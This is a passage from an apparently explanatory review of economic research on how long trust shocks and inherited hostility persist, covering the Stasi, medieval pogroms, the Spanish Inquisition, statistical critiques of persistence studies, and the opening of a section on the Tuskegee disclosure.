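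Even the date when the shock ended is uncertain. Since 1992, East Germans have been able to ask for their own Stasi files, and some have discovered which friends informed on them. Lichter and colleagues note that turnout was already lower in heavily watched counties in 1990, so the damage to political participation must have begun before the files opened. There is no measurement of trust in strangers from before 1992. Discoveries in the files may have lowered that trust again or kept it from recovering. If so, the half-life calculation starts too early.

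Moving away did not clearly restore trust. The estimated loss was 0.06 standard deviations for people who left their county after 1990 and 0.09 for those who stayed. The number of informers who had worked in the movers' new county made no measurable difference. This resembles the African finding that people take mistrust with them when they move, but the estimate for movers is too imprecise to rule out a full recovery.

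Lichter and colleagues see the smaller effects on the young as a sign that the Stasi's legacy may eventually disappear. Among people born from 1974 onwards, who spent only part of their childhood under the Stasi, the loss of trust is 0.06 sd and not statistically significant. However, the loss of trust in strangers does not shrink steadily from older to younger people. It is 0.10 sd for those born before 1945, 0.04 for those born in 1945–59 and 0.09 for those born in 1960–73. The survey had too few respondents born after 1989 to show whether parents pass the distrust on to children who never lived under the Stasi.

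### How quickly East and West converged

The border comparison concerns differences within East Germany, but other economists have compared East Germans with West Germans, mostly to find out whether communism changed what people want from the state. In *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, especially older East Germans, who had lived under communism for longer. The surveys asked whether the state or private forces should provide financial security, according to *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper.

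The two economists calculated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear, which is 20 to 40 years if a generation is 20 years, or 30 to 60 years if it is 30.

Later surveys could check this forecast. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) found that East Germans still had stronger preferences for redistribution than West Germans 27 years after reunification, around 2017. A forecast of complete convergence within 20 years of reunification would therefore have failed, while a forecast of convergence within 40 years remains open until 2030. The gap had narrowed, but at a slowing rate. Even young East Germans, some of them born after reunification, favoured a larger role for the state than young West Germans did, which Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln attribute to their parents' influence.

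A gap with a constant half-life closes by less each decade, so slowing convergence does not by itself mean that recovery has stalled. If the half-life is ten years, a forecaster who extended the first decade's trend in a straight line would expect the gap to close after 20 years, but a quarter of it would remain. Recovery is weakening only if the fraction of the remaining gap that closes each year falls.

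Applying this rate to trust would also be a mistake. Wanting a generous welfare state is neither distrust nor damage, and it seems to have had a different cause from distrust. Within East Germany, Lichter and colleagues found no link between the number of informers and support for redistribution (an estimated effect of 0.00 sd). Someone could lose socialist habits of thought and still be wary of strangers, or the reverse.

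### Differences older than the division

Another reason for the slowdown may be that part of the gap did not come from communism. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed socially and economically before the Second World War. The war and the occupying forces then affected the two sides differently. About a fifth of the East's population fled to the West before the Wall went up in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed. Becker and his co-authors therefore urge caution about studies that attribute present differences to communism.

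This objection applies to the comparisons of East and West, because a difference that predates the division can distort an estimated half-life even if the gap is closing. Suppose that East and West differed by 0.4 sd in 1990, that 0.1 sd of this was older than the division, and that the remaining 0.3 sd halves every ten years. After 27 years, about 0.05 of the 0.3 sd would be left, so the total difference would be about 0.15 sd. An analyst who attributed the whole difference to communism would calculate a half-life of about 19 years, nearly twice the true one, and would wrongly expect the last 0.1 sd to disappear.

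The objection largely doesn't apply to the Stasi study, which compares East Germans with each other. An old difference between East and West can't explain why two neighbouring eastern counties differ. The flight to the West matters only if more people, or different kinds of people, left from one side of a district border than from the other.

Neighbouring counties could have already differed before 1949. Lichter and colleagues checked data from the 1920s and 1930s on religion, turnout, extremist voting and employment, and found no statistically significant differences within pairs. But the margins of error reach about 0.4 standard deviations across counties, so the check could easily miss a moderate difference. The data also don't include a direct measure of trust.

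### Does an effect last as long as its cause?

Two cases suggest, but do not establish, that an effect lasts about as long as its cause. Germany was divided for 45 years, from 1945 to 1990, and convergence was predicted to take 20 to 40 years after that. The slave trade lasted over 400 years and left traces more than a century after it ended.

These cases have hardly tested the rule, though, because all three effects should end after the latest surveys. Under the rule, the effect of the division should end in 2035 and that of the slave trade around 2300. The Stasi existed for almost 40 years, so its effect should end around 2029, but the last of these measurements of trust in strangers dates from 2008. The rule could therefore be badly wrong without contradicting any of the survey results so far.

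The rule is also vague about what "last" means. A gap with a constant half-life never quite reaches zero, so the effect ends only when surveys can no longer detect it. Suppose the half-life is ten years and a survey can detect gaps down to 0.05 sd. If a 20-year cause opens a gap of 0.2 sd, its effect remains detectable for 20 years, which matches the rule. But each doubling of the gap adds only one half-life, so the effect of a 40-year cause that opens a gap of 0.4 sd remains detectable for 30 years, and the effect of an 80-year cause that opens a gap of 0.8 sd remains detectable for 40 years.

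Longer exposure also doesn't reliably produce a larger gap. It seems to have done so for attitudes to redistribution, which differed most from those in the West among older East Germans. But the Stasi's effect on trust in strangers was about the same for people born in 1960–73, who were under 30 when the Wall fell, as for people born before 1945, who had lived with the Stasi throughout its existence.

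## Pogroms, the Inquisition and hostility across centuries

*Persecution Perpetuated* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2012) found that German towns whose citizens murdered their Jewish neighbours during the Black Death were still more hostile to Jews in the 1920s and 1930s than towns that had left them unharmed. This seems to contradict the idea that an effect lasts about as long as its cause, which would mean that a massacre lasting a few days should leave no trace after a few generations.

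### Towns with and without a pogrom

The plague killed between a third and half of Europe's population in 1348–50. Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells, and confessions extracted under torture spread the story from town to town. The authorities often tried to protect the Jews but seldom succeeded. In Basel, citizens marched to the city hall and made the council swear to burn the city's Jews. The rumours did not lead to violence everywhere. Brussels wrote to warn Aachen that Jews might poison its wells, but there is no record of violence there.

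Voigtländer and Voth found 325 towns with Jewish communities in both periods and clear evidence of whether a pogrom took place in 1348–50. Of these, 235 (72%) had a pogrom. They compared the towns with and without pogroms on six signs of antisemitism after the First World War.

| Measure | Towns without a medieval pogrom | Towns with one |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 1.1% of towns | 8.2% of towns |
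| Vote for the DVFP, a radical antisemitic party, 1924 | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Nazi vote, 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Synagogue damaged or destroyed, November 1938 | 79.1% of towns | 93.8% of towns |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, 1935–38 | 0.59 per 10,000 people | 0.86 per 10,000 people |

The first row gives the study's best-known result, that attacks in the 1920s were about six times as likely in towns with a medieval pogrom. But that result is based on 19 attacks in 232 towns with a medieval pogrom and only one attack in 88 towns without. If attacks had occurred in two more of those 88 towns, the ratio would have been 2.4. The other rows are based on more events, and their results are all in the same direction.

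Combining the six measures into one index gives a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups of towns. This is a standard deviation among towns, which vary less than people do, so the figure isn't comparable to the 0.10 sd loss of trust among individual East Germans. With 72% of towns in one group and 28% in the other, the difference accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the index.

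The two economists also matched each town to the nearest towns with the opposite history, typically about 20 miles away, and found differences of similar size. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1% of the vote in Wertheim, which had had a pogrom, and 1.6% in Königheim, six miles away, which had not.

A split on the German right provides good evidence that antisemitism, rather than a general lean to the right, set these towns apart. After the murder of the Jewish foreign minister Walther Rathenau in 1922, the nationalist DNVP expelled some of its loudest antisemites, and the DVFP broke away with a similar programme and far more hatred of Jews. In 1924 the DNVP did 2.7 points worse in towns with a medieval pogrom than in towns without one, while the DVFP did somewhat better. The Communist vote was about the same in both groups. However, Voigtländer and Voth can't distinguish antisemitism from a dislike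 of minorities in general, because Jews were the largest minority in both periods.

The link between medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote disappeared as the party grew. After controlling for population and religion, places with medieval pogroms gave the party an extra 1.4 percentage points of the vote in 1928. The estimate was about the same in 1930 but no longer statistically significant, and by 1933 it was slightly negative and indistinguishable from zero. The party had toned down its antisemitism after 1928 and was winning votes on economic issues. A forecaster who measured antisemitism by the 1933 vote would have concluded that the medieval difference was gone, but synagogue attacks and deportations were still more common in those places years later.

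### A difference older than the plague

Voigtländer and Voth treat the pogroms of 1348–50 as a sign of attitudes that already existed, rather than as a trust shock. Towns that had pogroms in those years had already seen more attacks on Jews before the plague than other towns had (0.48 per town against 0.32). The study therefore measures how long a difference between towns lasted, whatever caused it. Forecasters can't use it to estimate how long a new event would influence people.

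It does suggest how slowly such differences can fade. If hostility was normally distributed across towns and the most hostile 72% all had pogroms, the gap between towns with and without pogroms would have been about 1.7 sd in 1349. To shrink to 0.3 sd by about 1930, it would have had to halve two and a half times, or about once every 230 years. Pogroms surely tracked hostility less closely than that, which means a smaller gap at the start and a longer half-life. If the link is real and the gap faded steadily, 230 years is close to a minimum for the typical town.

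This persistence is striking because there were hardly any Jews in Germany for much of the time. Few returned after the pogroms, and in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries the major towns expelled most of those who remained. By 1550 Jewish communities had largely disappeared from the country, and they did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century. Generations of townspeople must rarely have met a Jew, so they had few quarrels that could feed their hostility and few ordinary dealings that could correct it. Mistrust within an African village or an East German town could sustain itself, because wary people give each other reasons to be wary, but hatred of an absent group cannot sustain itself in this way.

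Local customs may instead explain some of the persistence. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968. Passion plays portrayed Jews as the killers of Christ, and some churches displayed obscene carvings of Jews with a sow. These carvings appear in about 5% of the towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 and in none of the others. In 1819, riots against equal rights for Jews broke out in 6% of the pogrom towns and 1% of the rest.

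Only a small minority of towns had a carving, so carvings can't account for the whole pattern. But a yearly festival renews hostility each time people hold it, so some of the hostility that seems to have lasted six centuries may have been much more recent.

### Trade and migration

The medieval difference did not last everywhere, and the exceptions are more useful to a forecaster than the average.

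Among towns in the Hanseatic League, a trading association in northern Germany and around the Baltic, a medieval pogrom does not predict antisemitism in the twentieth century. Voigtländer and Voth estimate that outside the League, towns with a medieval pogrom were 0.31 standard deviations (sd) more antisemitic than towns without one. Inside the League, pogrom towns were 0.13 sd less antisemitic, a difference of effectively zero. The gap closed because hostility declined in the formerly violent towns. Among towns with a medieval pogrom, League members were 0.66 sd less antisemitic than non-members, while among towns without one, membership made no clear difference.

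The south had no Hanseatic towns, so the two economists scored southern towns on four signs of openness to commerce: self-government under the emperor, incorporation by 1349, a market charter and a navigable river. The gap is 0.38 sd for southern towns of average openness and 0.08 sd for those one standard deviation more open. The medieval record stopped predicting behaviour in open towns, but not because their people had become more tolerant, since these towns were about as antisemitic in the twentieth century as closed ones.

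The gap in hostility between damaged and undamaged places can close because the damaged ones improve or because the others get worse. A comparison between places therefore can't establish recovery unless it also shows how the level of hostility changed in each group.

Population growth weakened the medieval link most. Voigtländer and Voth compared the strength of the link with growth up to 1933 in 110 cities whose 1750 population is known. The gap was about 0.69 standard deviations where growth was one standard deviation below average, and it had vanished where growth was one standard deviation above. German cities grew mainly through migration, as Essen, Berlin and Düsseldorf did. The link was also weaker in industrial towns, but that effect faded once the economists allowed for population growth, which suggests that migration weakened the link more than industry did.

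Before 1820, only about 2% of a typical town's people in each generation were newcomers. Voigtländer and Voth calculate that at that rate, rising to 10% after 1820, more than half of the people in such a town in 1920 had direct ancestors living there in 1350.

The same arithmetic gives a half-life. Suppose newcomers arrive with average attitudes and pass them on to their children, the old families never change their minds, and a generation lasts 30 years. The difference between two towns then shrinks only as newcomers dilute the old families.

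| Newcomers per generation | Half-life of the difference between towns |
|---|---|
| 2% | about 1,030 years |
| 10% | about 200 years |
| 20% | about 90 years |

The medieval towns could therefore have kept their reputations for centuries simply because so few people moved in, even if feelings there were not unusually strong. In a country where a fifth or more of each generation comes from elsewhere, equally stubborn attitudes would leave a local difference with a half-life of less than a century. A forecaster who applied the German duration to a modern city would also be assuming a medieval rate of migration.

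Dilution can remove differences between places without changing anyone's mind, though. The Africans who left their ancestral homelands seem to have kept much of their mistrust. If people take their attitudes with them, a grievance can seem to disappear in a comparison of towns when migration has only spread it more thinly across the country.

Trade may also have weakened hostility, because where merchants depended on outsiders, hostility cost money and parents had a reason not to teach it. Voigtländer and Voth favour this explanation for the Hanseatic towns, but trading towns also attracted migrants, so the effects of trade and migration are hard to separate. The medieval link was no stronger in rugged country or in places far from any larger city, though it should have been if isolation preserved hostility. Voigtländer and Voth tested seven such comparisons, so one or two of the results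 may be partly due to chance. Migration has the best support because it has a clear mechanism and the largest effect.

### Hostility is not low trust

The six measures in the German study all concern attacks on Jews, votes against them or denunciations of them, and none records whether people trusted each other. The later surveys that Voigtländer and Voth used in related work also measure attitudes to Jews rather than trust, with questions such as whether respondents would mind a Jew marrying into the family. A person can hate a minority and still trust their neighbours completely, and a mob even depends on some trust among its members.

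Research on the Pale of Settlement, the part of the Russian Empire where Jews were allowed to live, suggests that the two can move in opposite directions. *Persistent Antimarket Culture* (Grosfeld, Rodnyansky and Zhuravskaya, 2013) compares people who now live on either side of the Pale's old border, as the Stasi study did across district borders. Residents of the former Pale support markets less and are less likely to be entrepreneurs, but they are more trusting. Both the dislike of markets and the trust are stronger near the sites of pogroms, even among places that once had similar Jewish populations.

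Grosfeld and colleagues' explanation is that non-Jews who lived beside Jews defined themselves against them, rejecting the commerce they associated with Jews and relying more on each other. In an earlier version, Grosfeld and colleagues called this "bonding trust" and traced the pattern to the former presence of Jews rather than to the people who later moved into their towns.

Bonding trust is confidence within a group, and a survey may fail to separate it from generalised trust, which is broader. Jews were 30% of the urban population of Eastern Europe before the Second World War, according to Grosfeld and colleagues, and hardly any live there now. For someone in a former Pale town today, "most people" are nearly all members of the old majority, so trust within that group will look like generalised trust. An analyst who used trust to measure past harm would find higher trust near the pogrom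 sites and could wrongly conclude that the violence had been beneficial.

In Germany, persecution seems to have left a different and narrower kind of distrust. European Jews historically specialised in financial services, and *Historical Antisemitism, Ethnic Specialization, and Financial Development* (D'Acunto, Prokopczuk and Weber, 2017) found that people in counties with more antisemitism in the past trust finance less today. They save about as much as other Germans but own fewer stocks, keep less in the bank and are less likely to have a mortgage, even though they are just as likely to own a house. Neither present-day antisemitism nor the local supply of financial services fully explains this.

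Their generalised trust is about the same as everyone else's. If D'Acunto and colleagues are right, hostility to a group became lasting distrust of the trade linked with it. That is closer to institutional trust than anything in the pogrom study, and it suggests that people can distrust one kind of institution for generations without becoming suspicious of strangers. A forecast about AI deception could therefore be right about lasting distrust of online news but wrong about lasting damage to generalised trust.

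### The Spanish Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition is more relevant to the question, because it gave people a reason to fear that others would report what they said. It operated from 1478 to 1834. A trial began with a secret denunciation, and the main evidence usually came from people the accused knew, such as relatives and acquaintances. More than a quarter of trials concerned "heretical propositions", which covered blasphemous remarks as well as theological writings. Inquisitors usually announced sentences at large public ceremonies.

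The Inquisition tried relatively few people, about 380 a year in all of Spain. Like the Stasi, it influenced many more people than it punished, because anyone might be an informer. But it lasted about nine times as long as the Stasi did.

Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, collected records of more than 67,000 trials and linked most of them to a modern municipality. They measured the Inquisition's intensity in each municipality as the share of years with surviving records when it tried at least one local person. They preferred this to a count of trials because a single visible case could frighten a whole town. One standard deviation of this measure is 0.058, or about one more year with a trial in every 17.

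The Inquisition's records are nearly complete for the Toledo and Cuenca tribunals, but few survive from Valladolid. About 53% of municipalities have no recorded trial, and some of these must have had trials whose records were lost.

The Inquisition is a better guide to trust than the pogroms are, because the economists had more than 26,000 answers from 2006–15 to the usual question about generalised trust. Each standard deviation (sd) of persecution intensity is associated with 0.03 to 0.05 sd less trust, or about two percentage points if a third of people say yes. Going from no persecution to a trial in half of all years would imply a loss of 0.20 sd, or nine points, but few municipalities were persecuted that heavily.

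Municipalities with more intense persecution also have less schooling and lower incomes. In a municipality with trials in half of all years, the share of people with at least a secondary education would be 2.7 percentage points lower, against an average of 47.5%. Each additional standard deviation of intensity is associated with about €330 less annual income per person. The income figure is less certain because Drelichman and colleagues estimated local income from the brightness of lights at night. When they used official estimates based on tax returns, which omit small places and are distorted by tax evasion, the association was statistically indistinguishable from zero once they included all the control variables.

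Inquisitors might have chosen poor or suspicious places to begin with. On wealth, the evidence points the other way. The Inquisition paid for itself out of fines and confiscations, and in Castile its intensity was five times higher in places that had a hospital, most of which dated from the early sixteenth century. Since towns and civic groups funded many of these hospitals, the persecuted places may also have been unusually good at cooperating. Allowing for hospitals leaves the trust estimate slightly larger than before. Nobody measured trust itself before 1478, however, and Drelichman and colleagues don't claim to have established cause and effect in a strict sense. (They also report that the trust result survives a correction for the resemblance between nearby towns, the main point on which later re-tests have challenged persistence studies.)

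If the Inquisition did lower trust, the effect may have lasted through poorer education rather than the memory of denunciation. Inquisitors went after educated people and banned books, which made learning dangerous, and people with less schooling tend to trust others less. A town that fell behind in education could therefore have lower trust today even if nobody there inherited a fear of informers, just as unemployment may account for part of the gap in East Germany. The remedy would then be better schools, and the half-life of the lost trust would depend on how quickly they improved.

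The surveys took place about 175 years after the Inquisition ended. If one standard deviation of intensity had opened a gap of 0.32 sd by 1834, the gap would have halved three times to reach 0.04 sd, a half-life of 59 years. If the gap was only 0.04 sd in 1834, it has not faded. The economists also found more support for the Carlists, an ultra-conservative and highly religious movement that fought a series of wars between 1833 and 1876, in the parts of Catalonia, Valencia and the Balearic Islands where persecution had been more intense. This shows an early effect on politics and religion, but the path of trust between 1834 and 2006 remains unknown.

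The literary inquisitions of Qing China, which punished people for what they wrote, are a possible parallel. *‘Forgetting’ or ‘Precipitation’* links them to slightly lower trust today in people generally, in relatives and in neighbours. The estimate is largest for neighbours, as it was in Africa.

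## Testing whether a centuries-long effect is real

The studies of the slave trade, the pogroms and the Inquisition compare places, or peoples with a homeland, and report more mistrust or hostility where these events were more severe. But places near each other are alike in almost everything, including religion and rainfall. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation, and it can make a past event and present-day attitudes look connected when they aren't. A forecaster should check a persistence study for it before using the study to estimate how long a trust shock lasts.

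### Why unrelated maps match

*The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Kelly, 2019) explains the problem with two landscapes. The first is a map of towns in which each town's height is its average income. Rich towns usually border rich towns, so the map has rolling hills. A second map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, will have rolling hills too. Some hills on one map will line up by chance with hills or valleys on the other. Since each hill covers many towns, one chance overlap looks like evidence from many separate towns.

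To judge whether a link is more than chance, economists divide the estimate by its standard error, the typical size of its chance error, to get the t-statistic. If there is no link and each town is an independent piece of evidence, t will be further than 2 from zero only about 5% of the time. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a link at least as strong as the one observed. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

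Conley and Kelly (2024), in a later paper with the same title, used simulated maps to measure how badly this convention fails. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome", taken from two unrelated maps. Neighbouring towns resembled each other about as much as they do in real data. They then estimated the link between the two variables, and repeated the exercise many times.

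| Size of t, in either direction | If towns were independent | On realistic maps |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 5% of runs | 38% of runs |
| Above 3 | 0.3% | 21% |
| Above 4 | 0.006% | 8% |

T-statistics of 4 or 5, which are common in persistence studies, are weaker evidence than they look when neighbouring towns are similar. If the towns were independent, a t above 4 would occur by chance about once in 16,000 runs, but here it occurred in one run out of 12. To keep false positives down to 5%, a researcher would have to require a t of at least 4.4. Similar neighbours add little new information, and by Conley and Kelly's figures, these 250 towns estimate an average no more precisely than about 12 independent towns would.

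Real towns also bunch together, which makes the problem worse. Kelly repeated the exercise with the locations of 229 German towns from between the wars. When the resemblance between towns faded out over 200 km, almost a quarter of the unrelated maps gave a t-statistic above 4. Müller and Watson (2024) reach the same conclusion by a more theoretical route in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression*, showing that strong resemblance between neighbours produces false links even after the usual corrections.

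Comparisons across an old border can also mislead. Kelly drew a line down the middle of maps of random noise and compared the two sides. With moderate resemblance between neighbouring points, half of the maps showed a "significant" difference at the line. This is a concern for research on the Pale of Settlement, which compares the two sides of one long border. The Stasi study is less exposed because it compares 51 pairs of neighbouring counties along many borders, and a single chance cluster of high values can't lie on the same side of all of them. Müller and Watson's simulations also favour comparing near neighbours. Several ways of subtracting nearby places' values from each other reduced or removed the false links, as long as the standard errors allowed for any remaining resemblance.

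### Placebos, map controls and large clusters

Conley and Kelly's placebo test replaces the real historical data with computer-generated maps. On each fake map, neighbouring places resemble each other as much as they do on the real one, but the data have no connection with the present. The researcher reruns the study's regression on many of these maps. If the fake histories often "explain" the present as well as the real history does, the study's result is weak evidence of a lasting effect.

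The test also checks whether a study's standard errors are accurate. If they are, about 5% of fake histories should give a significant result. Conley and Kelly could run this check on 24 of the 30 leading studies they examined. They report a median false-alarm rate of 27%, though the rates they list for individual studies have a median of about 21.5%. The rate was 14% for the slave trade study and 7% for the Inquisition study.

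Shuffling the data at random is a more familiar kind of placebo, but it doesn't work for geographic data. If Argentina gets Sweden's history and Brazil gets Mali's, neighbours no longer resemble each other, so the shuffled data lack the pattern that can produce a spurious result. The economists who studied the Stasi used this kind of shuffle, and fake data that kept neighbours alike might well have matched their result more often.

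A second check is to control for location. Many variables change gradually across a region, as income does from Italy's rich north to its poor south, and any two that follow the same geographic pattern will look related. Conley and Kelly first added simple controls, using latitude and longitude for regional studies and world regions for global ones. Ten of the 30 results stopped being significant, even though many of the standard errors were still too small.

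They then used a more flexible control, a smooth surface fitted across the map that can follow broad regional patterns but not differences between neighboring towns. The regression estimates the effect of history only from the variation that this surface doesn't capture.

Even so, neighbours may still resemble each other. The last step is to divide the map into a few very large regions, usually four, and treat each as roughly one piece of evidence. Economists more often use many small clusters, such as counties, but neighbouring small clusters resemble each other. Most places in a large region are far from its boundary, so they have less in common with places in other regions. In one of their corrections, Nunn and Wantchekon allowed for resemblance between nearby African peoples, but only up to three degrees, or about 330 km, on a continent some 70 degrees across.

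After all of this, two of the 30 studies remained significant at the 5% level. The median p-value had originally been 0.002. If none of the 30 effects were real, one or two studies would still pass by chance, on average, so passing doesn't prove that these two effects are real.

### The three legacies retested

The two survivors and the two other results that matter most for trust and hostility have these p-values in Conley and Kelly's tables.

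| History and present outcome | Original method | Simple map controls | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave exports and trust in neighbours | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Medieval pogroms and the Nazi vote in 1928 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Inquisition trials and income | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| Folk tales that punish tricksters and trust | 0.004 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |

The slave trade result easily survives the simple controls but collapses in the last column. That column differs from the one before it in the mesh and the large regions, but Conley and Kelly also added dummies, variables that give a group its own baseline level of trust, for the Fon, the Yoruba and the Ibo. They say these roughly represent the main cities of western Nigeria, though the Fon live mostly in Benin. Slavers took very large numbers of people from all three groups.

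The dummies remove much of the variation at issue. Slave exports don't vary within a group, so a group with its own baseline can't contribute to their estimated effect. The dummies therefore exclude three of the hardest-hit groups from that estimate. However, the original survey covered 185 groups, some of the others also lost many people, and a continent-wide effect should show up among them. Conley and Kelly don't report the full method without the dummies, so their tables don't show how much of the collapse comes from the three groups and how much from the mesh.

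The estimate itself seems to have vanished rather than become less precise. Even with uncorrected standard errors, which usually make effects look too certain, the p-value is 0.74. In an earlier set of slides, *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly (2020) reports that controlling for map trends or extreme areas cuts the slave trade estimate to 13% of its original size and the pogrom estimate to 46%. The 2023 critical review of persistence studies found something similar when it left out Benin, Ghana and Nigeria. The finding may still hold for one stretch of the West African coast, but the evidence for the whole continent is poor.

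If the loss of trust in 2005 was 13% of the original estimate of 0.16 standard deviations, it was about 0.02. A gap that shrank from 1 standard deviation in 1900 to 0.02 in 2005 has a half-life of about 19 years, compared with 40 years under the original estimate.

For the pogroms, the p-value of 0.07 is close to the conventional threshold of 0.05, and Conley and Kelly get values from 0.09 to 0.12 in an appendix when they vary the number of regions. Which side of 0.05 these values fall on matters little. Some link between whether a town had a pogrom and its 1928 vote remains likely, but it is less certain than the original article suggests.

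Of the links Conley and Kelly retested, the Inquisition's link with income holds up best, but they did not retest its link with trust. They also ran a stricter version of the large-region method, which estimates the effect separately in each region and then checks whether the regions agree. This raised the p-value for income from 0.03 to 0.34.

The other surviving result does concern trust. It links trust today to how often a society's traditional tales punish tricksters. This suggests that differences in trust can be old, but folk tales are not a shock, so the result can't show how long damage from a shock lasts. So none of the 30 regressions shows a lasting loss of trust from a past shock once the full method is applied. The Stasi study was not among the 30.

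### When the tests disagree

Kelly's two papers rank the studies differently. In 2019 he found that random noise outperformed slave exports in 2–9% of runs and the pogroms in 45–58%. In his 2024 paper, the pogrom result looked much stronger than the slave-export result. The 2019 paper used regressions with few controls, and Kelly chose the spread of the noise by judgement. The 2024 paper used the studies' full controls and estimated the spread from the data.

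Kelly (2021), in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, applied several accepted spatial corrections to the same regressions. Depending on the correction and its settings, the t-statistic ranged from 0.8 to 8.2 for the slave trade and mistrust, and from 1.1 to 2.5 for the pogroms. The choice of correction and settings could therefore make the slave trade result statistically insignificant or highly significant. A claim that a persistence study "survives spatial correction" is hard to assess without knowing which correction the researchers used and whether they tried others.

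### What a failed test leaves open

An insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent, as Conley and Kelly stress. Their method is more reliable than an ordinary test but less sensitive. With four large regions, the t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 instead of 2 to be significant. If a real effect is three times its standard error, an ordinary test would detect it about 85% of the time, but the four-region test would detect it only about 53% of the time.

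As a rough rule, if an effect of that size fails the test, the odds that it is real should fall by about half, because a real effect fails 47% of the time and an imaginary one 95%. A pass is much stronger evidence and should multiply the odds by about ten.

Conley and Kelly also tested only one leading regression from each article. For the pogroms, they tested the Nazi vote and left out the other five signs of antisemitism. They did not retest the comparison of each town with its nearest neighbours of the opposite history, which should be less vulnerable to chance geographic patterns. However, the six signs are not separate confirmations, because they all come from the same towns and an accident of geography that produced one of the links could have produced others.

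The best-known defence comes from Hans-Joachim Voth, who co-wrote both the pogrom and the Inquisition studies. Voth (2020), in *Persistence – Myth and Mystery*, concedes that wrongly attributed causes are common in the field, as is p-hacking (trying analyses until one comes out significant), but he questions the critics' statistics and concludes that persistence is real. He was answering the early critiques, so his defence doesn't settle whether the results withstand the 2024 method. In the published version of his survey, he also urges economists to take seriously causes other than culture, such as economic geography. A port may stay a port for centuries, and its people may stay wary or open because of what they do for a living, without inheriting any attitude from the victims of a medieval event.

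Both sides agree that a large t-statistic is not enough. Kelly concludes in his slides that "strong evidence comes down to historical scholarship", and Voth wants research on mechanisms and on when persistence breaks down. The most useful extra evidence is a pattern that a coincidence between two maps could not easily produce. The mistrust that Africans kept after leaving their ancestral homelands is a good example, although other features of the homeland, such as religion or farming, could still explain it.

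### Shocks that left no trace

Even perfect statistics would not correct for the choice of which events to study. An economist who finds that a medieval massacre had no effect on modern voting has much less to offer a journal than one who finds a link, and may never write up the result. Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, counted 75 persistence articles published in ten leading economics journals since 2001, but nobody knows how many comparisons other researchers ran and abandoned.

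Suppose, for illustration, that economists examine 100 past shocks, that 20 of them left a lasting legacy, and that the tests detect 80% of real legacies. Suppose also that the tests have a false-alarm rate of 27%, the median that Conley and Kelly give. The tests will then detect 16 of the 20 real legacies and wrongly flag about 22 of the 80 shocks that left none. If economists publish every positive result and no negative ones, the journals will report about 38 legacies, of which only 16, or about 43%, are real.

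The answer depends heavily on how common real legacies are, which is what the forecaster wants to know in the first place.

| Shocks that really left a trace | Real share of reported legacies, with 5% false alarms | With 14% (the slave trade study's rate) | With 27% (the median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 100 | 64% | 39% | 25% |
| 20 in 100 | 80% | 59% | 43% |
| 50 in 100 | 94% | 85% | 75% |

The 27% may be too high for this purpose. It counts false links in both directions, and a researcher who expects the slave trade to lower trust might not publish a finding that it raised trust. If only links in the expected direction are published, the rate halves and the share of links that are real rises to about 60%. The 27% may also be too low, because an economist who can choose among several outcomes and sets of controls has several chances to find a false link.

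Stricter tests would make the published record considerably more reliable. The four-region test detects 53% of real legacies and wrongly reports one in 5% of cases where none exists. Economists using it would find only about 11 of the 20 real legacies but report just four false ones, so nearly three-quarters of the published results would be real.

Selection also inflates estimates of how long shocks last, even when every published legacy is real. Suppose 100 shocks each open a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, with a half-life of 10 years in 80 cases and 60 years in the other 20. When a researcher surveys people 120 years later, the fast-fading gaps have shrunk to about 0.0001 standard deviations, too small for any survey to detect, while the slow-fading ones are still at 0.1. The published legacies would then all have a half-life of 60 years, even though 80 of the 100 shocks had a half-life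 of 10.

Averaging the published half-lives would mislead a forecaster, because it estimates how long a shock lasts given that its effect was still detectable a century later. The forecaster needs an estimate for shocks whose outcomes are not yet known. In *Historical Persistence*, Acharya, Blackwell and Sen call the conditions under which persistence does and does not occur the main open question in the field. To answer it, researchers have to choose which shocks to study before they know which ones had lasting effects, and publish null results as well as positive ones.

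## Trust shocks followed year by year

Studies that follow a shock from its beginning are less prone to this bias because they include shocks that lowered trust at the start, whether or not the drop lasted. But most stop after a few years, and many measure behavior, such as whether people saw a doctor or moved their savings, but not trust itself.

### The Tuskegee disclosure

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 600 poor black men around Tuskegee, in Macon County, Alabama. About two-thirds of them had syphilis, and the Service wanted to see how the disease progressed untreated. Most of the men believed they were receiving treatment. The Service went on observing them for decades after an effective treatment existed, until the story reached the press in 1972.

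Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tested whether news of the Tuskegee syphilis study drove older black men away from doctors. The whole country heard the news, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. They assumed that it had more effect on people who resembled the victims and lived near them. They then measured whether the difference in use of medical care between black and white men aged 45–74 changed more after 1972 near Tuskegee than far away. They repeated the comparison with black women in place of white men. Like the comparison of neighbouring counties in East Germany, this method can't detect a loss of trust that was the same everywhere.

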